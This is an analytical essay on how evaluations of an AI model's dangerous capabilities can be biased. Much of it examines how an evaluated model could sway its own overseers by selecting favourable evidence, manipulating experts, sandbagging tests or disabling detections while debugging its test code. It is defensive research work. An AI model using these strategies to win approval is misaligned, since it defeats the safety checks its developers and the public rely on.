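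Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. In one question, METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, and the median answer was three times. In three other questions, it asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

AI can increase a researcher's speed much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on experiments that would have taken 36 hours without AI. They spend the other 10 hours on interactive dashboards that would have taken 84 hours without AI, and that they would never have built without it. All this work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher reports working three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of unaided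 experiments, the week produced the equivalent of $36+20=56$ hours of unaided work, or 1.4 times as much as the researcher would have produced in 40 hours without AI.

Wording also mattered among the value questions. METR designed two of them to be inverses of each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce last month's value should also say that, without AI, they would have produced half as much value in one month. The answers were noticeably inconsistent. A company that asked only one of the questions could not have detected this.

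Respondents may have overstated even their gains in value. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected or may do different work. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

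The results suggest that a fast or pleasant model could raise staff estimates without raising output, but this is an inference, because none of METR's studies varied a model's manner while keeping its work the same. Staff asked about last month have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may remember the tasks that went smoothly more easily than the checking and corrections. They could also mistake comfort for productivity. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

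If the inference is right, a pleasant manner would hurt M in a safety assessment, because M needs a low estimate. Tedious interactions would help it more, although developers have commercial reasons to train models to avoid them. In a survey about which model the company should keep using, M would benefit from being pleasant.

Researchers can avoid self-reports by measuring work directly, but then they need other assumptions. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent to estimate that the agent reduced the time spent on the tasks where they used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter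 of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That calculation assumes that code is as good and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Later staff polls

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations, one respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of work on the surrounding software.

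Whether this looks like a change depends on which Opus 4.6 figures are used. If the one and the four in the later survey were different people, five of 18 respondents (28%) put Mythos Preview at 50% or higher. That is a large increase from the Opus 4.6 results after the follow-up, when none of the 15 clear answers were that high. But it is slightly lower than the share before the follow-up, when five of 16 (31%) had given a higher answer than "unlikely", even though Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on all five research tasks in the same summary. The samples are too small to settle which comparison is more accurate, but a company that wants to track staff opinion over time needs to handle follow-ups the same way each time.

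A separate Slack poll of about 130 staff suggested that Mythos Preview had made them around four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the meaning of "productive" was unclear. If it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, the author would expect full automation of AI research much sooner. By that definition, the author estimated a gain of about 1.55 times.

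Redwood Research suggested surveying employees who understand the different meanings and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not representative. METR similarly recommended asking managers or people who study productivity. Both proposals should reduce misunderstandings, but a small group with a common interest may also share a bias.

Even an accurate figure for individuals does not measure how much the whole company speeds up. If AI doubles the speed of a third of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes a sixth less time, a speed-up of only 20%.

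### The November assessment of acceleration

By November 2026, METR had much more evidence to compare with staff opinion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic that drew on employee surveys, about 15 interviews, staffing data, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The investigation found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

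The surveys were now one source among several, but interpreting the evidence still required judgment. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

The result also makes it harder to justify discounting what staff report, because staff who overestimate their own gains can still be right that something important has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

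Short summaries of the finding lost some of its meaning. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a summary that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. That sentence omits the limitation to well-specified tasks and simplifies METR's baseline.

Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was less than double had a similar effect to the box marked "under 50%". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both are accurate, but only the first shows how close the estimate was to the threshold.

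On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement supports METR's objection in May that a question about replacing researchers could miss an acceleration that happened while the researchers were still there. It does not show that the staff were wrong about Opus 4.6, an older model that they had judged against a different threshold.

### LLM judges told what their verdict will cause

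Information about what depends on an answer can also affect LLM judges. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from harmless answers and refusals to openly harmful text. Each judge saw every response under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences, and the other three each included one: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

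The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging borderline harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. The researchers had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. They suggest that mentioning high stakes of any kind may lead a model to avoid conflict, but they did not test this explanation.

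The typical effect was much smaller and less consistent. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each combination of judge and consequence across two benchmarks, but its detailed results imply drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. In the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, judges became more lenient in 46, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. On the second benchmark, the judge with the highlighted drop became slightly stricter with borderline responses when told about deployment. All three judges are older models, so current ones may react differently.

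Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 cases and concluded that reading the reasoning would not reveal the bias. But the lack of any matches is surprising, because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which a judge might easily use when discussing harmful requests. The search may not have worked as intended.

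Background information can also change the answer under evaluation. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separately measures how other models' opinions affect a model revising its answer and the judge rating the revision. Without that separation, a developer could attribute a higher rating to a better answer when the judge had only become more lenient.

A developer can easily leave the consequences out of an LLM judge's instructions, but employees are harder to shield from them because they usually know why the company is asking and may have a stake in the release.

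## When the evaluated system supplies the evidence

Even if M's developer fixes all these problems, some of the experts' evidence about M may come from M itself. Economic theory suggests that whoever selects the evidence can sway even an evaluator who makes no mistakes.

### Persuading a perfect reasoner

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate even though the judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and applies Bayes' rule without error.

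The same numbers also fit a safety decision. An evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is safe, and approves it if that probability reaches 50%. The sender, who chooses the test, wants approval whether or not the system is safe. The evaluator never approves without a test, and approves 30% of the time if the test reveals the truth.

The sender's best choice is a test that every safe system passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. After a pass, the probability that the system is safe is

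$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=50\%$$

which is just enough for approval. Systems pass this test 60% of the time, so the evaluator approves 60% of the time, and half of the approved systems are unsafe. The evaluator makes the right decision in 70% of cases, exactly as often as by rejecting everything without a test. Every result was true, yet the evidence did the evaluator no good.

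Bayes' rule limits the sender because the evaluator's beliefs after the test must average out to the 30% they started from. In this example, those beliefs are 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four. The highest possible approval rate is therefore the starting belief divided by the threshold. If the evaluator demanded 90% confidence, the sender could win approval only a third of the time, and one in ten approved systems would be unsafe.

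M's panel blocks release if it estimates at least a 15% chance that M could replace a researcher. If the experts start at 20%, evidence that revealed the truth would let M through 80% of the time. If M selected the evidence perfectly, this could rise to about 94%, because $0.80/0.85\approx0.94$. About 70% of the models that really could replace a researcher would then pass.

A sender whose evaluator already leans towards approval has a simpler strategy, which is to show nothing that might change the evaluator's mind.

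### Does the commitment assumption fit an AI system?

The theory assumes that the sender commits to a test, that the evaluator knows which test the sender chose, and that the sender can't hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as a real-world case. They also show that the outcome stays the same if the sender can withhold results, as long as the evaluator knows which test took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. A sender with less power to commit can never gain more, so 60% is an upper limit in the example.

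An AI system fits this description only in part. Its weights are usually fixed before an evaluation, so in a sense it has committed to a way of behaving, but the evaluators don't know which one. The developer normally chooses the main tests, so it matches the prosecutor more closely than M does. M comes closer to that role when it runs extra tests or decides which results go into its digest.

The upper limit then becomes unreliable, because it depends on the evaluator understanding how the sender selects the evidence. Suppose a system takes five independent versions of the test above and reports a single pass. An unsafe system will pass at least one version 94% of the time. An evaluator who thinks there was only one test still takes a pass to mean a 50% chance of safety, and so approves 96% of systems, of which 31% are safe.

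### When the evaluator makes mistakes

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the theory to evaluators who update their beliefs incorrectly. The paper shows that the method for finding the sender's best strategy still works for a large class of these errors, and uses it to examine when persuasion helps the sender and when it harms the evaluator.

The safety example shows how errors can work in either direction. The evaluator starts with odds of 3 to 7, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the strength of the evidence. An evaluator who neglects the base rate gives too little weight to the starting odds, while one who underreacts gives too little weight to the evidence. The table uses the square root of the underweighted quantity, which halves its weight on a logarithmic scale. It also assumes that the sender chooses the best test for each evaluator. The error sizes are invented.

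| Evaluator | Unsafe systems that pass | All systems approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Gives the base rate half weight | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Gives the evidence half weight | 18% | 43% | 87% |

Base-rate neglect leaves the evaluator worse off than having no evidence, which can't happen to a perfect reasoner. An evaluator who underreacts to evidence is harder to convince, so the sender has to offer a stricter test, and the evaluator ends up making better decisions than a perfect reasoner would. Bervoets, Faure and Renou cite de Clippel and Zhang for the general point that a receiver's errors can lead a sender to reveal more information.

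Removing bias is therefore not enough while the system selects the evidence, and removing the wrong bias could make matters worse. Training a sceptical evaluator to give evidence its proper weight would raise the share of unsafe systems that pass from 18% to 43%. But scepticism helps only if the system responds with better evidence. If staff have already fixed a good test, an evaluator who underreacts to the results may reject safe systems that passed it.

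The calculation also assumes that the sender knows the evaluator's error. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a sender who must discover the bias while trying to persuade, which is closer to the position of a model that many panels assess in turn. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops the calculation's assumption that the sender has only one test and lets the sender reveal information gradually. An expert who questions M over several weeks would give it that opportunity.

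Adding an independent test may achieve nothing if the test is weak. Suppose staff add a test that every safe system passes and half of unsafe ones fail. A sender who knows this can switch to an easier test that six in seven unsafe systems pass. A system that passes both tests again has a 50% chance of being safe, and the approval rate is still 60%. If the sender had to choose its test before learning about the staff's test, the rate would fall to 45%. A stricter independent test, which only one in five unsafe systems passed, would lower the rate to 44% or less whatever the sender did.

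### Checking a model's answers

Unlike both kinds of evaluator in the theory, real evaluators have to work out for themselves how much to trust a model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people do this when they know that a model is usually but not always right.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first estimate, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final estimate. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants also read arguments that the model wrote for both options.

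Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. When the model's direct answer was wrong, 72 of participants' 192 final answers (37.5%) were right, below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that it helped when the model was wrong. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Their probability estimates were also less accurate overall, because people who had not read the arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. Deference can therefore improve the average score even when the protocol is meant to catch the model's errors.

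Not all 72 successes reflect good judgment. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the correct option. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. Looking for contradictions works on a confused model, but a model that had consistent false beliefs or deceived competently would produce few contradictions.

Study 2 gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

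The guidance did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with guidance did significantly worse in the first wave, but the gap disappeared in the second, whose participants earned \$15 for most correct answers and had slightly different instructions. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. GPT-4 was not told to mislead anyone, so a system under evaluation can waste an evaluator's time with weak advice even without gaming the evaluation.

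After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

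That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Online sources might have led people to some of the wrong answers anyway. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to do the same research without seeing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues did recruit ten people to work without AI, but the group was too small to settle the question and was not part of the random assignment. They were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly everyone.

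Hiding the model's answer may not fully solve the problem either, because if the nine experts expect M to call itself harmless, they may start with that belief whether or not they read its self-assessment. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply to the simple protocols they tested and provide little evidence about whether people can supervise stronger models by other means.

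### Knowing when to defer

Earlier results had looked better. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better on exam questions and reading comprehension than the model alone or people alone. Participants said they questioned the model closely, which suggested they had learned to spot its errors.

When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that participants sent more messages on the exam questions they got wrong, an average of 5.6 compared with 4.5 on those they got right. In a replication, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

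Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows them. Together they score $0.20+0.80\times0.70=76\%$, better than the model alone, even though the person never detects an error by examining the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and conversation length made no significant difference on reading comprehension. But the result weakens the case that people were supervising the model successfully. It also gives developers a useful comparison, since a protocol in which evaluators examine M's answers should do better than one in which they simply accept them.

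### Advice from a single strong model

In experiments that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, a judge heard from one AI adviser, which was told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Since the adviser was right half the time, more agreement would not by itself lower accuracy. The judges' agreement must have risen more when the adviser was wrong than when it was right. For example, if agreement rose from 80% to 85% when the adviser was right and from 40% to 60% when it was wrong, accuracy would drop from 70% to 62.5%.

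An adviser that chooses its own answer can hide the same weakness. If it is right 90% of the time, the more trusting judge in this example will be right 80.5% of the time but still accept 60% of the adviser's errors. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested such advisers in 2024, with weaker language models as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over a single adviser, but judges did better with debate when the model was wrong, much as people did with two arguments in Study 1.

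None of these experiments quite reproduces the case that matters most for gaming, in which the adviser has been trained on how strongly it convinces its judge. Fabien Roger argued in 2024 that a realistic test should start with this training. Neither Kenton's team nor Recchia's did this, so their results may understate the problem. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model much more accurate.

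### Manipulation and its results

Evaluators might hope to protect themselves by watching for manipulative language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested how closely such language is linked to people changing their minds. The paper reports nine Google DeepMind studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants stated a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide money between two funds. One group then read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side but was instructed not to deceive or invent facts. For a third group, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear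 or guilt.

The table gives the share of participants who changed sides, among those who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model favoured.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective on investment, where it also made people more willing to stake part of a real bonus on their choice. On health, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and less helpful on that topic, perhaps because of its safety training, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results also differed by country, particularly between India and the other two, so a test on one population may not predict the effect on another.

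Akbulut and colleagues then had an LLM judge look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the model changed people's views about equally often in both conditions, with no significant gain from the instructions.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

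Filtering manipulative phrases out of M's answers would probably leave much of its influence on its evaluators intact. The model told not to deceive could still choose which true points to make, as the sender does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on political persuasion in which the number of facts in a model's messages mattered more than tailoring the messages to the reader.

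The participants were members of the public considering invented funds and supplements, and an expert judging an AI system might be harder to persuade. Part of the effect may come from having a conversation, since the comparison group only read cards. Because the researchers gave the model its goal, the study measures how well the model can persuade, not whether it would try to influence its own evaluators.

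### A model that debugs its own tests

A system that works on the test software can affect the evidence before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own tests. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model and considered its standard training unlikely to produce them. It was less confident about the future, warning that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

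Critics welcomed the openness but objected to the arrangement. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Peter Wildeford's reply that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and his call for independent evaluators with real authority. Mowshowitz adds that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers get only days to test the model. In the second part of the review, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision to release the model but warns that the process behind it is breaking down.

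The critics have a point, because finding no bad goals is less reassuring if the model worked on the tests that looked for them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and sound tests would detect this 80% of the time. A clean result would then lower the probability to about 2%, but only to about 6% if a misaligned model could disable half of those detections. The result would still be evidence, but much weaker than staff believed.

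How far this applies to Opus 4.6 depends on which tests the model worked on and how carefully staff reviewed the changes. The system card reports testing by outside organisations, including AISI, which gives the company some evidence that does not depend on its own software. No one has shown that the model distorted a result.

Debugging can also introduce bias even if M has no misaligned goal. Staff under time pressure are more likely to investigate a surprising score than an expected one. If they ask M why a score is unexpectedly high, M may correctly find and fix an error, while errors that made other scores too low remain because those scores looked normal. To address this, staff can have M check a random sample of results and have a person or an unrelated model review any change that affects a score.

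## How panels pass on or reduce a shared bias

When M supplies some of the evidence, nine experts may catch what one would miss, depending on what they read, when they see one another's answers, and how staff combine the results.

### The IDEA procedure

The IDEA protocol adapts the Delphi technique, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it. Before making their first private estimates, the experts may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not each other. An analyst then sends everyone a graph of all the answers, labelled with codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion, asking, for example, what could make the true value higher or lower. After the experts make their second private estimates, the analyst averages the best guesses,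 lower limits and upper limits separately.

The procedure has done well where researchers could check the answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the spread of coral disease. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

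In their guide, Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background figures, even irrelevant ones, which can bias the whole group. They therefore recommend withholding such material until the discussion, so that each expert's first estimates rest on their own reasoning and sources.

AI risk studies have given experts much more information at the start. In the pilot that Murray and colleagues published in March 2025, every expert started from the same estimate, a 25% chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware without a language model. The fuller method they proposed later that year supplies as much context as possible, including base rates and incident reports. Experts need this information because they can't judge how much a model adds without knowing what it adds to. But an error in the shared baseline can affect every estimate.

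An outside reviewer may catch such errors before the panel sees them. Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. A test with one reviewer and three planted errors is too small to show how often reviewers would miss subtler mistakes.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the method to study ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The risk model had ten quantities, such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step, and five levels of AI capability, so an expert might have to make 50 estimates per round. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI.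 Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in prediction, led the discussion between rounds.

The study combined the final answers by repeatedly choosing an expert at random and sampling from that expert's distributions. This preserves disagreements that averaging would hide. If half a panel says 5% to 10% and the other half says 40% to 50%, averaging the limits gives 22.5% to 30%, a range that nobody on the panel believes. However, random sampling doesn't correct an error that all the experts share.

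### Why a larger panel is not enough

Averaging shrinks individual errors but not a shared shift. With a shift of $b$ and independent individual errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ estimates has a mean squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose experts share a shift of 5 percentage points and have individual errors of 15 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the panel's average is then 15.8 points for one expert, 7.1 for nine and 5.2 for 100, and no panel of any size gets below 5. Reducing the shift to 2 points would lower the error for nine experts to 5.4, nearly as much as adding 91 experts would.

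Some shared shifts come from the protocol. Participants in the March pilot saw the benchmark tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. Other shifts could come from the evaluated system. Murray and colleagues note that if an AI system underperforms on its tests, because it sandbags or its testers make too little effort, the low scores would reduce the estimates in every risk model built on them. They expect this source of error to outweigh any other.

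The size of the shift is hard to judge from how closely experts agree. In the December study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may mean an expert is too sure of an unusual opinion. But if M's digest had swayed everyone else, an expert who ignored it would also look like an overconfident outlier. The researchers acknowledge that the whole panel could be far from the truth.

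### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Changing how staff combine the answers helps only if some experts were unaffected by the cue. Suppose that without M's digest the nine experts would answer 14%, 16%, 18%, 19%, 20%, 21%, 22%, 24% and 26%. The trimmed mean in the table leaves out the highest and lowest answers.

| Effect of M's digest | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
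| The two highest experts answer 2% instead | 14.9% | 18% | 15.7% |
| All nine answer six points lower | 14% | 14% | 14% |

An average of 15% or more blocks M's release. If staff use the mean, swaying two experts is enough to let M pass, but the median and the trimmed mean would still block it. When the digest lowers every answer equally, all three methods let M through. Once a majority is swayed, the median can be distorted more than the mean. If the five highest experts all answered 2%, the median would be 2% and the mean 8.6%.

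The median can be more accurate than the mean when only one answer is badly wrong. Hemming and colleagues report a panel that estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count per tow on one reef. All but one of the experts answered 0.5 or less, but the other answer raised the first-round mean to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. The median would have been no higher than 0.5 even without the discussion.

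### Weighting experts by their past answers

Staff could also give more weight to experts who have proved reliable. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, does this with test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. A calibration score measures how plausible the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if those probabilities were right, and an information score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

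Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 expert studies in which weighting by performance improved the groups' judgments. But staff can use this method to find experts who resist M's influence only if the test questions include the same cue. An expert might be excellent at predicting earlier models' abilities from a plain table of scores and still rely too much on a persuasive digest. To test for this, staff would need questions with known answers about earlier models, along with digests those models had written about themselves.

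Even then, weighting works only if the experts differ in how far the cue moves them. If expert $i$ has weight $w_i$ and shift $b_i$, the panel's shift is

$$\sum_i w_i b_i$$

Suppose one expert ignores the digest and another lowers their estimate by six points. With equal weights, the panel's average falls by three points. Giving the first expert a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2 reduces the drop to 1.2 points. If both experts lower their estimates by six points, the average falls by six points whatever the weights, because the weights add up to one.

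The test questions could still reveal a shift that weighting cannot remove. With a downward shift of 5 points and individual errors of 15, the truth would be above a given expert's estimate about 63% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 50% on ten questions. It would be above the average of nine experts about 84% of the time. Staff should score each member and also check whether the panel's average tends to err in one direction. If it does, they could correct for the shift, provided they expect M's digest to have a similar effect.

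### Discussion as a correction

Discussion can reduce the shared shift. If one expert knows that M's 2% came from the hardest set of tasks and tells the others, all nine could correct their estimates. During the reef study, one participant changed an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6.

Whether the useful fact comes up depends on how the group works. In their chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation*, Wintle and colleagues write that groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows and neglect what only a few know. Everyone on M's panel has read the digest, so it is a natural subject for discussion, and the expert who examined M's raw work may say little.

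The chapter also describes an experiment in which groups had to share information to identify the best of several job candidates. Before the discussion, 11% of members chose correctly. Afterwards, 67% chose correctly in groups that had warmed up by debating a disagreement, compared with 22% in groups that had warmed up by reaching a consensus. This supports IDEA's rule that the discussion should test the reasons for an estimate without requiring agreement.

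Wintle and colleagues cite a study of 969 discussions among 211 teams in which talking improved accuracy only if the more accurate members had also been more confident. A cue that makes misled experts more confident could therefore cause discussion to spread the error. People may also keep doubts to themselves because early speakers seem to know better, or because disagreeing could harm their reputation.

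The March pilot suggests that discussion can strongly pull the estimates within a group toward each other. The researchers split the experts into two groups and gave both the same material. On the fourth task, the first estimates averaged 52% in group A and 34% in group B. After the groups held separate discussions, the averages were 58% and 33%. The estimates within each group had moved closer together, but the gap between the two averages had grown from 18 points to 25.

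Group A argued that a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while Group B argued that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles. Whatever the true figure, at least one group's average was off by more than 12 points, even though its members' answers were all within five points of each other. Only five experts answered this question, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer that convened only one group would have seen close agreement and no evidence of the other group's view.

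### Panels of simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) instruct five copies of a model to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy summarises their estimates and reasons without attributing them, and the simulated experts then revise their answers.

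Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels' estimates against known answers by having the panels predict how well an AI agent had done on a cybersecurity benchmark from descriptions and scores of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions on three benchmarks correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The predictions became much worse when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were using the evidence. The stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

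The simulated panels also came reasonably close to human ones. When they repeated the March pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. These results show that the panels can make good use of accurate evidence, but not that they would resist evidence that an evaluated system had selected or worded in its own favour.

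Five simulated specialists are also much less independent than five people. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the December ransomware study, different specialists simulated by the same model gave first estimates that were 2.4 points apart on average, while the same specialist simulated by different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the panellists saw the summary, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Much of the error in a single-model panel may therefore be common to all its specialists, and adding more specialists would not reduce that part.

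One question in that study produced such a shift. The briefing listed an average ransom of \$550,000 among victims who paid and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts took the question to be about the size of a ransom when a victim pays. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from the result, about \$165,000.

The fifth expert in the Claude panel read the question as intended and answered \$575,000 for the least capable AI system. After learning that this was unusually high, it lowered its answer to \$275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. That revision alone would cut the panel's average from \$254,000 to \$194,000. The median was only \$175,000 even before the revision, because the expert with the right interpretation was the outlier. The fifth expert in the GPT panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others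 had included the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first estimate for that system was within 6% of \$550,000.

They found the problem by reading the models' reasoning and seeing that the Claude panel's written explanations did not mention the multiplication. Rerunning the panel is also cheap, as repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about \$11. M's developer could run simulated panels with and without M's digest and compare the estimates. A large difference would show which parts of the digest deserve scrutiny, although people might react to those parts differently than simulated panelists do.

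### Judges related to the evaluated system

A simulated panel that uses a model from the same family as M may also miss errors in M's account of its own work, because models with similar training may misread the same passage or overlook the same flaw.

The December study came close to this arrangement. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts, and that model's score on one benchmark helped define the level of current AI in the risk estimates. Murray and colleagues found that the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the human experts expected from AI was sometimes more than ten times the model's estimate.

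Bias towards the Claude family is a poor explanation for the low estimates of risk, even though such estimates would favour it, because Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher estimates when Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to it. For the most capable AI system, its panel's estimate was 175 groups of attackers, compared with 30 for the human experts and 27 for GPT-5.1. The human experts may also have been wrong. The two studies used different instructions and different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

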